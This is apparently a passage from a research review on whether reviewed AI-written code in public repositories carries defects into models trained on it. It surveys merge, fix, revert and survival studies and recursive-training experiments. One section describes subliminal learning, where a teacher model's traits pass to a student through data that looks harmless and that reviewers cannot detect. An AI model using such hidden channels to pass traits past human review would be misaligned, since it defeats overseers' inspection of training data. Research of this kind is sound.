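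If AI writes a share w of merged code, and the defective shares of merged AI and human code are a and h, the defective share of the whole pool is a weighted average:

wa + (1 − w)h

| Merged human code that is defective | Merged AI code that is defective | Whole pool, with 20% AI code | Whole pool, with 60% AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| 10% | 8% | 9.6% | 8.8% |

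If merged AI code is as good as merged human code, the AI share makes no difference, however fast it grows. The calculation assumes that *a* stays the same, but merged AI code could get worse if agents take over harder tasks as their share grows.

### What merge rates measure

Most of the evidence on merged AI code comes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, report merge rates for 33,596 of these requests, which agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars:

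| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

The overall rate is 71%, or 76.8% excluding requests that were still open. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports 82.8% for people's closed requests in the same dataset.

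Merge rates are not a ranking of code quality. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) explains that developers who use Codex look at its work before they open a pull request, so discarded attempts aren't counted. Agents also do different kinds of work, and merge rates vary by kind. Projects merged 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. The developer who started the agent is often the only person who examines its code, and may be accepting it because it is what they asked for. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 requests and found that the submitter's characteristics dominated the outcome for both agents' and people's requests.

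Projects also differ in how readily they merge anything. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied closed pull requests in popular Python projects up to November 2025. By their counts, 91% of Codex requests and 79% of Claude Code requests were merged. After they adjusted for differences between projects, the rates were 74% for Codex and 84% for Claude Code, though that gap could be due to chance. Presumably many of the Codex requests went to projects that merge nearly everything.

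Pull requests are often refused for reasons that have little to do with the code. In a sample of 600 unmerged requests read by Ehsani and colleagues, 228 had closed without meaningful human attention, 142 duplicated other work, 99 had failed the project's builds or tests, and only 34 were incorrect or incomplete. Merging is still related to quality, since each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) found that security was the main topic of review in 5.6% of the rejected requests with comments, compared with 3.1% of the accepted ones.

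### Fixes after the merge

How often merged code later needs repair is a more informative measure. *Who Finishes the Job?*, published in September 2026, searched for later pull requests that corrected an earlier one. A candidate had to count as a bug fix, merge in the same project within 30 days, and change at least one of the same files. Many such pairs are coincidences, so the researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether the later request fixed something the earlier one had introduced. One researcher checked 60 pairs that the model had classified as fixes and found that 54 were correct, with the same accuracy for agents' and people's requests.

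The comparison covers 2,012 pull requests from AI agents and 4,063 from people, all merged by late June 2025 in projects with at least 500 stars. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' requests and 2.34% of the people's had a confirmed fix. In the 218 projects that had both kinds, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). With these rates, the weighted average implies that 2.6% of merged changes would need an early fix if AI wrote 20% of them, and 3.1% if it wrote 60%, a modest increase over the 2.3% rate for people's changes alone.

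Part of the gap may come from how people work with agents. Of the fixes to agents' requests, 70% came from the agent that had opened the original request, and about half of all first fixes arrived within a week. A developer using an agent may merge a first version quickly and correct it in a second request, whereas someone writing by hand would correct it before merging. If so, a snapshot of the repository taken a month later would contain the same code either way, but a dataset built from its history would also include the faulty version.

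The researchers compared requests within the same projects but did not match them by task or size, which matters because difficult changes seem to need more repairs. Among agents' requests in the same project that changed the same number of files, those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a later fix. The comparison also provides little evidence about Copilot and Cursor, which had hardly any usable requests before the cut-off date. The fix rates are minimums for both groups because they leave out fixes made after 30 days or in other files, and defects nobody noticed.

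Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no such disadvantage for agents. They compared 2,275 merged requests from agents with 2,275 from people, balanced by project and period, and traced later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines. Agents' requests introduced faulty lines as often as people's or slightly less often. The difference was statistically significant in only one of four periods, and it was very small even then.

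However, their tracing software is unreliable. In an earlier test by other researchers, only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced the bug. These errors make two groups look more alike. If the software wrongly flagged agents' and people's changes at the same rate, and agents' true rate of introducing bugs were 60% higher, the measured rate would be only about 23% higher. The errors could hide a disadvantage for agents, but they wouldn't by themselves make agents look better than people. *Who Finishes the Job?* deserves somewhat more weight because it checked what each fix corrected, though its confidence interval is wide enough that the difference could be very small.

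### Reverts and differences between agents

Agents can differ more from each other than they do from people. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, another study from September 2026, followed merged requests from AIDev for 90 days and looked for commits whose messages suggested a revert:

| Author | Merged requests followed | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed, including unmerged requests |
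|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | About 3,000 | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Codex's rate was lower than people's, while Devin's was higher and more than twice that of Codex. An average over all agents would hide this difference and mostly reflect Codex, which wrote about three quarters of the merged agent requests in the table. The effect of AI code on a training set may therefore depend heavily on which agents developers prefer in a given year.

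The revert rates may be misleading for two reasons. First, Kraishan counted revert-style commits to the file each request had changed most, and in a frequently edited file such a commit may undo someone else's work. That might explain why the rate for people is as high as 11.5%. Second, the agents' and people's requests came from partly different projects. All the human requests came from 810 projects that agents had also contributed to, but those projects contained only 9,750 agent requests, fewer than the table includes for Codex alone. If many of the other agent requests came from less active projects, fewer later commits of any kind, including reverts, would have touched their files.

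Kraishan also measured churn as the number of later commits to the most-changed file per 100 lines in the original request. The median was 5.3 for people and 0.5 for Claude Code, but Claude Code's requests were nearly ten times as long. For example, three later commits give a churn of 5.8 for a 52-line request and 0.6 for a 495-line one. The raw number of later commits differed only negligibly between Claude Code and people. None of the agents had higher churn per line than people did.

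Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that often signal a security weakness, such as a password written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code had the highest rate, 9.5%, perhaps because longer pull requests offer more places for a match. Cursor had the lowest, 1.6%.

### How long merged lines last

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested whether AI code is disposable, in the sense that developers soon rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged requests in 215 projects until somebody modified them or 2025 ended. Every line had at least five months in which it could change. They compared lines within the same projects using a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which agents' still-untouched lines get modified divided by the same rate for people's lines. A ratio below 1 means that agents' lines last longer.

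The ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.93. It was 0.76 for Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code together. The ratio for Devin was 0.95, which is compatible with no difference.

These figures give every pull request equal weight, and counting every line equally can give a different result. Suppose one request adds 900 lines, which a formatting tool soon rewrites, while nine others add 100 lines between them, which nobody touches. The share of code changed is 90% if every line counts equally, but 10% if every request does. In the real data, a single request supplied 41.6% of Devin's lines. When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant. With either method, they found no sign that developers modify agents' code sooner.

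They also classified why developers had changed the code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' lines and 32.5% of those that modified people's, a small difference. They warn that careless keyword searches can make the difference look larger, for example by matching "auth", meant to find "authentication", in the label "Co-authored-by".

Code can last longer and still need more fixes. If correcting the date search changed one line out of 50, *Who Finishes the Job?* would count the original contribution as defective, even though 98% of its lines survived. Lines can also survive because nobody uses the feature or has noticed the bug. Survival is therefore weak evidence on whether AI code works, though it is good evidence on whether projects throw it away.

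The labels "agent" and "human" are also imprecise. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent requests and found that the agent had written all the substantive changes in 67% of them. A person had written some of the changes in 22% and all of them in 6%. Some of the "human" requests may also contain AI code that nobody labelled. Both kinds of mislabelling make the two groups look more alike than they are.

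All these comparisons draw on AIDev, so they examine much the same projects and don't confirm each other as separate samples would. The agents are also old. In most of the studies, they ran on models available by July 2025, and even Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data that November. Agents have improved a great deal since then, which should have reduced their defects on any given task. But developers now give them longer and harder tasks, so the defect rate of merged AI code could have risen or fallen.

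### Comparisons of code that nobody reviewed

AI code looks worse in some studies that leave out the human acceptance gate. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took more than 500,000 Python and Java functions from public projects and had language models write a new version of each from its description. They then scanned both versions with static analysis tools. The same team extended the work to C in September 2026. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) cover 787,562 human functions, each with versions from three models:

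| | Human functions | AI functions (range over three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Python, at least one quality warning | 55% | 39–62% |
| Java, at least one quality warning | 34% | 27–70% |
| C, at least one quality warning | 46% | 42–49% |
| Python, at least one security warning | 5.6% | 5.7–8.0% |
| Java, at least one security warning | 3.0% | 6.1–19.6% |
| C, at least one security warning | 8.9% | 6.7–9.4% |

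The AI functions did worse on security in Python and especially in Java, while the quality results depended on the model. In C, the human functions had more of the most severe security warnings, mainly for code that can write past the end of a block of memory.

This comparison is between published human code and AI first drafts. Developers may have revised the human functions for years, whereas each model had one attempt, without access to the rest of the project, any tests or a reviewer's comments. The results are therefore better evidence about the code AI systems propose than about the AI code that projects merge.

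The models, released between 2023 and 2025, are also far behind current ones. They were GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B for C, and DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder for all three languages. As a check, Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Its functions triggered 933 quality warnings, compared with 947 for the human ones. At least one security warning appeared in 30% of its functions and 23% of the human ones, and the gap was clearest in Python. The researchers had picked tasks on which older models did badly, so the test may be harder on AI than a random sample would be.

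### Why warnings are a poor substitute for defects

Static analysis flags patterns in code whether or not they cause a failure. Of the 429,247 quality warnings for human Python code, 47% came from a single rule against using parts of a program whose names start with an underscore. By convention, those parts are not meant for use by other code, but experienced developers often use them on purpose. In C, many warnings concern functions with two neighbouring inputs of the same type, which a programmer could swap by accident, but C's own standard library contains such functions.

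A faulty rule can distort a comparison even more. An early version of Kraishan's security search counted ordinary import statements as a way to reach forbidden files, which inflated that category about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected it. Shorter code also gives a scanner less to flag. The older models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, partly because they left out error handling, and that missing code may be the real defect. No general rule would flag a date search that leaves out the last day, because the scanner has no information about which days the customer wanted.

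*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) scanned Python projects before and after merging 1,210 bug fixes by AI agents, taken from the AIDev dataset. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new issue. Of the 1,190 new issues, 89% were "code smells", signs that code may be hard to maintain, and only 48 were bugs. Nearly half of those bugs were calls that passed a function the wrong number of values, which can crash the program when that line runs. Such mistakes do get merged, but the study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents make more of them than people do.

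### Repetition and loss of variety

Merged AI code could have the same defect rate as human code and still make the pool less varied. Suppose again that people use a binary search in 0.2% of their date searches and AI systems never do. Its share of all date searches in the pool falls to 0.16% when AI writes 20% of the code and to 0.08% when it writes 60%. In the 60% case, the technique would appear less than half as often in a successor model's training data as in purely human code, and recursive training would be more likely to lose it.

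Improta and colleagues looked for this kind of uniformity. The AI functions contained 12–15% fewer distinct tokens than the human ones, but this is expected because they were also about half as long. Better evidence comes from a test of predictability, in which the researchers replaced all names and values with placeholders, then measured how well a simple statistical model could predict each token from the ones before it. For Python, the remaining uncertainty was about 0.95 bits per token in human code and 0.75–0.82 in AI code. AI code was also more predictable in Java and C.

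Using several companies' models wouldn't necessarily restore the variety. In all three languages, each model's code resembled the other models' code more than it resembled human code, but this result comes from the older models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote functions nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, but Improta and colleagues don't report how predictable its code was.

Most of the evidence on merged code is about repetition. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a study of AIDev in which agents' code was more redundant than people's, and reviewers raised relatively few objections to it. In the scans by Cynthia and colleagues, the most frequent warning was about text repeated in several places. Reviewers do notice some repetition, and according to Haider and Zimmermann, 14% of the review comments on agents' pull requests asked for restructuring, simplification or the removal of redundant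 code. But repeated text within a project is a different problem from every project choosing the same design, and nobody seems to have compared the variety of designs in merged AI and human code.

### Matched tasks, followed for a year

A fair comparison would randomly assign open issues to either current agents or developers working without AI, and have the same maintainers review the results. Researchers would then follow each merged change for a year. Assessors who didn't know whether a person or an agent wrote the change would decide whether later fixes corrected a defect in it or adapted it to something new. The main difficulty might be finding enough developers who still write code without AI.

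A longer follow-up could allow a smaller trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in 30-day fix rates from *Who Finishes the Job?* (2.34% against 3.68%), the researchers would need about 2,550 merged changes in each group. If a year of follow-up revealed more defects, so that the rates were 10% and 15%, about 680 in each group would be enough. To measure variety on the same tasks, the researchers could also record which libraries and designs each change used.

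Randomly assigning tasks to agents and people would show whether agents write worse code when the work is equally difficult. To predict the effect on training data, researchers would also need to know which tasks agents do in practice. If agents mostly get routine changes, their merged code could have fewer defects than people's even if agents are worse at every kind of task. That advantage would shrink as developers gave agents more difficult work.

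## Whether training on accepted code makes the next model worse

Reviewers merge some defective AI-written code, but the defects harm a successor model only if it learns them and later training doesn't correct them. Researchers can test this by training models on generated code and then evaluating the code those models write. Song and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the cycle of code review and training, but they used automatic filters instead of human reviewers.

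### Five rounds of training on a model's own code

The experiment used four open code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers trained the model further on those to produce the next model.

They compared five ways to select the programs. One kept everything. A compile filter kept programs that Python could compile, which rules out syntax errors but doesn't involve running the program. A quality filter rejected programs that were very short or repetitive. The other two were forms of self-review, in which the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the top quarter. One ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each program, and the other by how likely the model was to label each one "good" rather than "bad".

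These are the scores before the first round and after the fifth:

| Model and test | Start | No filter | Compile filter | Quality filter | Self-review by probability | Self-review by label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 0.171 | 0.073 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 0.294 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.032 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 0.372 | 0.043 | 0.098 | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
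| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.582 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.071 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 0.274 | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 0.492 | 0.172 | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 0.287 | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.134 | 0.159 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 0.388 | 0.214 | 0.090 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.148 |

Every model got much worse under every rule, and none kept much more than 60% of its starting score on either test. On a third test, LiveCodeBench, which uses harder competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 0.238 to below 0.01 under every rule.

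Which filter did best is much less clear. On HumanEval+, self-review by label had the highest final score for Qwen2.5-Coder, SantaCoder and StarCoder2. On MBPP+, the compile filter had the highest final score for Qwen2.5-Coder, but StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter. Averaged over the four models, the final MBPP+ score was 0.122 without a filter and 0.081 with the compile filter.

Chance could explain many of these differences, because each result comes from a single training run. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so Qwen2.5-Coder's scores of 0.098 and 0.122 differ by the equivalent of four problems. Scores also fluctuated between rounds. If the experiment had stopped after the fourth round, the compile filter would have looked useless or harmful, because Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.134 on HumanEval+ with the filter and 0.128 without it, and 0.074 on MBPP+ with the filter and 0.132 without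 it.

A side experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers reversed some of the filter's decisions at random to see how much its accuracy mattered. On HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, the model kept 23% of its starting score with an accurate filter, 4% when 5% of the decisions were wrong, and 26% when 20% were wrong. A filter that makes more mistakes shouldn't produce a better model, so differences of this size are probably weak evidence about the filters.

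### How much of the damage came from AI-written code

More than half of the drop in scores came in the first round. If defects were building up over generations, the scores should have fallen gradually. Without a filter, the average HumanEval+ score fell from 0.276 to 0.175 in the first round and to 0.088 by the fifth. With the compile filter, Qwen2.5-Coder's MBPP+ score dropped from 0.582 to 0.045 in one round and then partly recovered.

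A plausible explanation is that the training itself damaged the models. The researchers trained each model for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs, and such narrow training can overwrite much of what a model learned in pretraining. They did not train the same models in the same way on 5,000 human-written programs for comparison. If models trained on human-written code had declined as much, AI authorship would not explain the decline.

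The compile filter was also weaker than its effect on the data suggests. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the fifth round, 33% of the unfiltered programs counted as valid when the researchers ran them, compared with 90% of those that passed the filter. But "valid" seems to include programs that stopped because a library was missing. In a related check of 500 programs that had passed the filter, the reported pass rate of 89% included 11% that ran without an error and 78% that stopped at a missing library. Neither check tested whether a program gave the right answer.

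The compile filter therefore caught nearly all programs with broken grammar but could not detect wrong answers. The models still got worse, which is good evidence that valid syntax isn't enough to prevent decline, but weak evidence about the effect of a filter that catches half of ordinary bugs.

Song and colleagues call the compile and quality filters "human-style" because the filters' rules stay the same when the model gets worse. No person reviewed any code, and the paper acknowledges that the filters are automatic stand-ins. The main runs also added no fresh code, whereas real training sets keep much of their older human-written code. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping such code can stop errors from growing without limit.

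The researchers also tried combining the filter with new, verified examples, which made up 5% of the training set. After five rounds, that model kept 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% when it trained only on filtered programs and 36% with no filter. Verified examples are unlikely to do harm, so the lower score may again be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a small supply of good code can't prevent this kind of training from making a model worse.

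### When a model approves its own work

Song and colleagues also prove a theorem about how self-review can fail. Accepted code contains program c in proportion to p(c | x) · r(x, c), the model's probability of writing it times the gate's probability of accepting it. Suppose that the model gives the same acceptance probability, κ, to everything it is likely to write for task x. The share of program c in the accepted code is then

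p(c | x) · κ / [sum of p(c′ | x) · κ over all programs c′] = p(c | x)

because κ cancels and the probabilities add up to 1. The next model trains on the same mixture as it would with no review.

The theorem describes what happens once self-review stops distinguishing between programs, but it doesn't show that self-review will reach that point. In the experiment, self-review by label always kept a quarter of the programs, so it could fail only by choosing a quarter that was no better than the rest. It failed this way on one measure in the fifth round, when 32% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder kept counted as valid, about the same as the 33% without a filter. Yet the model trained with this kind of self-review had the highest HumanEval+ score, so the self-review may still have selected for something useful.

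A second result is more encouraging about AI reviewers. Suppose an AI's probability of accepting any given program is always within ε of an outside reviewer's, and the outside reviewer accepts at least a share z of what the model writes. Then the two pools of accepted code differ by at most ε/z. If ε is 5 percentage points and the outside reviewer accepts 78% of the code, no more than 6.4% of the pool differs. An AI reviewer is therefore safe for training data to the extent that it agrees with a good outside standard. If the outside reviewer misses most security flaws, an AI that closely agrees with it will miss most of them too.

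### Ten generations without a filter

In *Chasing Shadows*, a study of common mistakes in security research, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a longer experiment. They trained a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on 50,000 Python samples, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that. They continued for ten generations, training each new model only on the previous model's output.

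Evertz and colleagues measured the change by having the first trained model predict the code that each later generation wrote. Its perplexity rose from one generation to the next, so the code was becoming less like what the first model had learned. Perplexity also varied more between samples, so some became much stranger than others. They conclude that the collapse Shumailov and colleagues observed in ordinary text can also happen in code.

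The experiment did not include running the programs or testing whether they were correct. Unfamiliar code is often broken, but an unusual and correct solution would also raise the perplexity. The experiment had no filter between generations and kept none of the original samples, so it shows what happens without any safeguards. As the dataset's name indicates, StarCoder2 rather than human programmers generated the original samples, and an execution filter selected them.

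### Filters that contain information about the right answer

Training on generated data can also make a model better than the one that produced the data. In Feng and colleagues' matrix experiment, the first model learned from 200,000 examples and was right about 20% of the time. The researchers used it to generate up to 10 million new examples and trained new models on them from scratch. Without a filter, the new models were worse than the first, even with 50 times as much data. With a filter that kept only the right answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

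They also tested imperfect filters, which kept every right answer and let through a fixed share of the wrong ones. The threshold in their theory is 1/(1 + ψ/φ), where ψ and φ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the filter keeps. In practice, the new models overtook the first one when this expression reached about 0.65. Because these filters kept every right answer (φ = 1), ψ was then about 54%, so a filter had to catch about 46% of the wrong answers. If it had also rejected 10% of the right ones, it would have had to catch about 52% of the wrong ones to reach the same threshold.

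By this standard, reviewers who find half of ordinary bugs would be close to the point where selection starts to help, and reviewers who find 21% of unfamiliar security flaws would be far below it. But the comparison is loose, because about 80% of the first model's answers were wrong, a much higher share than is likely among pull requests. With fewer errors, a weaker filter should be enough. On the other hand, the filter in this experiment made random mistakes, whereas reviewers may keep missing the same kinds of flaw.

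More data can't make up for a poor filter. In a simulation with a moderately inaccurate filter, models trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than models trained on more, probably because extra data averages out only random errors, not systematic ones.

Feng and colleagues then tested news summaries. They trained Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of human-written summaries and had it summarise all the articles. A model trained on the eighth of Llama 2's output that most resembled the human-written summaries did better than one trained on the entire human-written collection. Llama 2 also improved when it selected its own best summaries. The researchers explain that it was choosing among summaries of articles it had not trained on, which gave it new information. Song and colleagues' models had a fixed set of prompts, which may be one reason self-review helped them less.

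Yi and colleagues explain why an imperfect judge often helps at first. A model trained on few examples makes large random errors, and a judge reduces these by rejecting the most implausible outputs. But the judge's own mistaken beliefs bias the model in a particular direction. Filtering helps as long as the reduction in random error outweighs this bias.

In their linear model, each round multiplies the distance between the model and the judge's beliefs by at most ρ, which is less than 1, apart from random noise. If ρ is 0.8, then ignoring noise, at most about a third of the original distance remains after five rounds and about a tenth after ten. Without a judge, nothing pulls the model towards any particular answer. Larger synthetic datasets can then limit the noise but can't bring the model closer to the truth.

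They also ran a 15-round test with news summaries and a language model of 135 million parameters. In each round, they kept only the one-eighth of the model's summaries that were closest to human-written ones. With this filter, the scores improved over the first rounds and then levelled off. Without it, they fluctuated around their starting level. Recursive training therefore doesn't always cause a decline like the one in the code experiment.

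The filters that worked best in these studies compared outputs with correct or human-written answers, which is a much stronger check than compiling a program. A maintainer's review falls between the two, because the maintainer may know what customers expect from the date search but has no correct version to compare it with.

### What happens when the training code is cleaner

Removing defects from the training data is another way to test whether they pass into a model. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), researchers collected 4.4 million Python functions and found at least one quality issue in 4.98% of them. They trained one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model, on the whole collection and another on only the functions without issues, then had both generate the same 551,000 functions. The copy trained on the whole collection produced issues in 5.85% of its functions. The copy trained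 on the cleaned data produced significantly fewer and was just as good at writing working code.

This result supports the claim that models inherit flaws, and it can be used to estimate how many they add. If the first copy reproduced flawed functions at the rate it saw them, it also introduced flaws into about 0.9% of the others. That is far below the 5% in the earlier illustration, where the defective share settles at e/d. The estimate is very rough, because DeepSeek-Coder had already learned from other code in pretraining and because quality issues are not the same as bugs.

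*Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) reports a similar experiment with code smells. Models trained on a cleaned version of CodeSearchNet, a public collection of functions, wrote code with fewer smells, while those trained on the original version wrote code with more smells than before. CodeSearchNet dates from 2019, before today's AI coding tools, so training on unfiltered human code can make a model's output worse too. Removing AI-written code from training data may therefore not be enough to protect models. In *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025), the smells in AI-written code correlated strongly with those in human-written code, as one would expect if models learn them from people, but that study did not vary the training data.

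How much filtering helps depends on what is removed. In one comparison described in the review by He and colleagues, removing code with syntax errors lowered the share of invalid output only from 7.13% to 6.68%. In another study, researchers pretrained models with the same design, settings and amount of data, and found that removing code that failed to compile made the output more correct. This is better evidence about compile filters than Song and colleagues' experiment, because the models learned from scratch and the rest of the training data stayed the same.

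In the review's most striking example, a model trained on security fixes that people had checked by hand was better at writing both secure code and working code than one trained on an unchecked set about 19 times as large. Careful human selection can therefore help far more than volume. But these people were selecting training data and looking for specific problems, which a maintainer with 500 open pull requests is not doing.

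Other attempts have had mixed results. In one study, a combined redesign of the training data improved every model, but neither restructuring the code nor correcting mismatched descriptions had a statistically significant effect overall on its own. He et al. also found that most of the research concerns correctness, and only one paper linked maintainability problems in training code to the same problems in a model's output. They call for more studies that change only one property of the data.

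Most of these experiments are good evidence that models reproduce flaws a program can find automatically, but a developer can remove such flaws from a dataset without human reviewers. Human review matters most for defects like the faulty date search, and a developer would have to find those among millions of files before removing them.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A successor model may also learn things from AI-written data that no reviewer could see in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except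 numbers, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. After training, the student is more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

The effect also occurs with code. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers had the teacher write code, removed every sample that contained the word "cat", and used another model to find subtler references. The student still acquired the teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also become more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait isn't enough.

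If a trait like this were harmful, code review would never catch it, because no single program would look wrong. However, the student and teacher in these experiments start from the same base model, as in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), and many successor models don't meet that condition. A company could meet it by training its model further on code from its own agent. A model trained from scratch on a mixture of many companies' output does not meet it, so these experiments give little reason to expect the same effect there.

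Even with a shared base model, the effect can be fragile. Many researchers fine-tune models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A setting called *rank* determines how many are added. Nief and colleagues found that a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but only 9.1% at rank 4 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers left out the standard instructions that had accompanied the training examples, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights, as developers normally do in pretraining.

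The effect could still occur in commercial models. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. But the trait passed on in those tests was a favourite animal, which is very different from a bad coding habit. It is unclear whether a model that tends to leave out the last day of a date range could pass on that tendency through programs that are all correct.

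### Comparing merged, rejected and unreviewed code

None of these experiments used code that real reviewers had accepted or rejected. To measure how review affects a successor model, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on code with different review histories. Each model's training data would include the same large body of human-written code, plus one of four additions: AI-written changes that reviewers merged, AI-written changes that they rejected, AI-written changes that entered a project without review, or more human-written code.

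The amount of AI-written code should vary too. If the amount of human-written code is held constant, the amount of AI-written code would have to be about 0.11 times as large to make up 10% of the training data, 0.43 times as large for 30%, and 1.5 times as large for 60%. At each size, the models trained on additional human-written code would get as much of it as the other models get of AI-written code, so that the effect of dataset size isn't mistaken for an effect of data quality.

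Merged and rejected changes tend to come from different projects and serve different purposes, so the researchers should also match them by project, agent, programming language, size and date. They should record why reviewers rejected each change, since code that duplicates other work or breaks a policy on AI may be sound. If the rejected group contained mostly such code, review would seem to have little effect on quality even if reviewers were good at catching bugs.

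Merged code could be better because reviewers chose it or because they had it corrected. Researchers could separate these effects by training one group of models on the changes as first submitted and another on the same changes as merged. If the two groups performed similarly, the one-pass formula, which leaves out corrections, would be a reasonable guide.

There may already be enough data for a small version. By GitHub's count, agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026. If 1% of these were public and usable, a quarter of those were closed without being merged, and each contained about 600 tokens, that month would supply about 165 million tokens of rejected code. That could make up 10% of the training data for a very small model. A larger model would need several months' worth.

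The researchers would test each model on problems with thorough hidden tests and count particular defects, such as boundary mistakes and unchecked input. They should also record which libraries and algorithms each model uses, to measure variety. Each group would need several training runs. If scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the researchers would need about 16 runs per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

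If models trained on merged code wrote fewer defects than models trained on rejected or unreviewed code, review would be improving the training data. If the models trained on merged code still wrote more defects than the models trained on additional human-written code, reviewers would be missing AI-written defects, and the next model would be learning to repeat them. The researchers could then give every model the same reinforcement learning with tests. If that removed the differences, developers could rely on later training to correct what reviewers miss, at least for defects the tests cover.

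Testing whether defects build up would take more than one generation. The new models would have to write changes for the same projects, and maintainers would have to review those changes before another round of training. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure both quantities in the e/d illustration: how many new defects each model adds and how many of them people catch.
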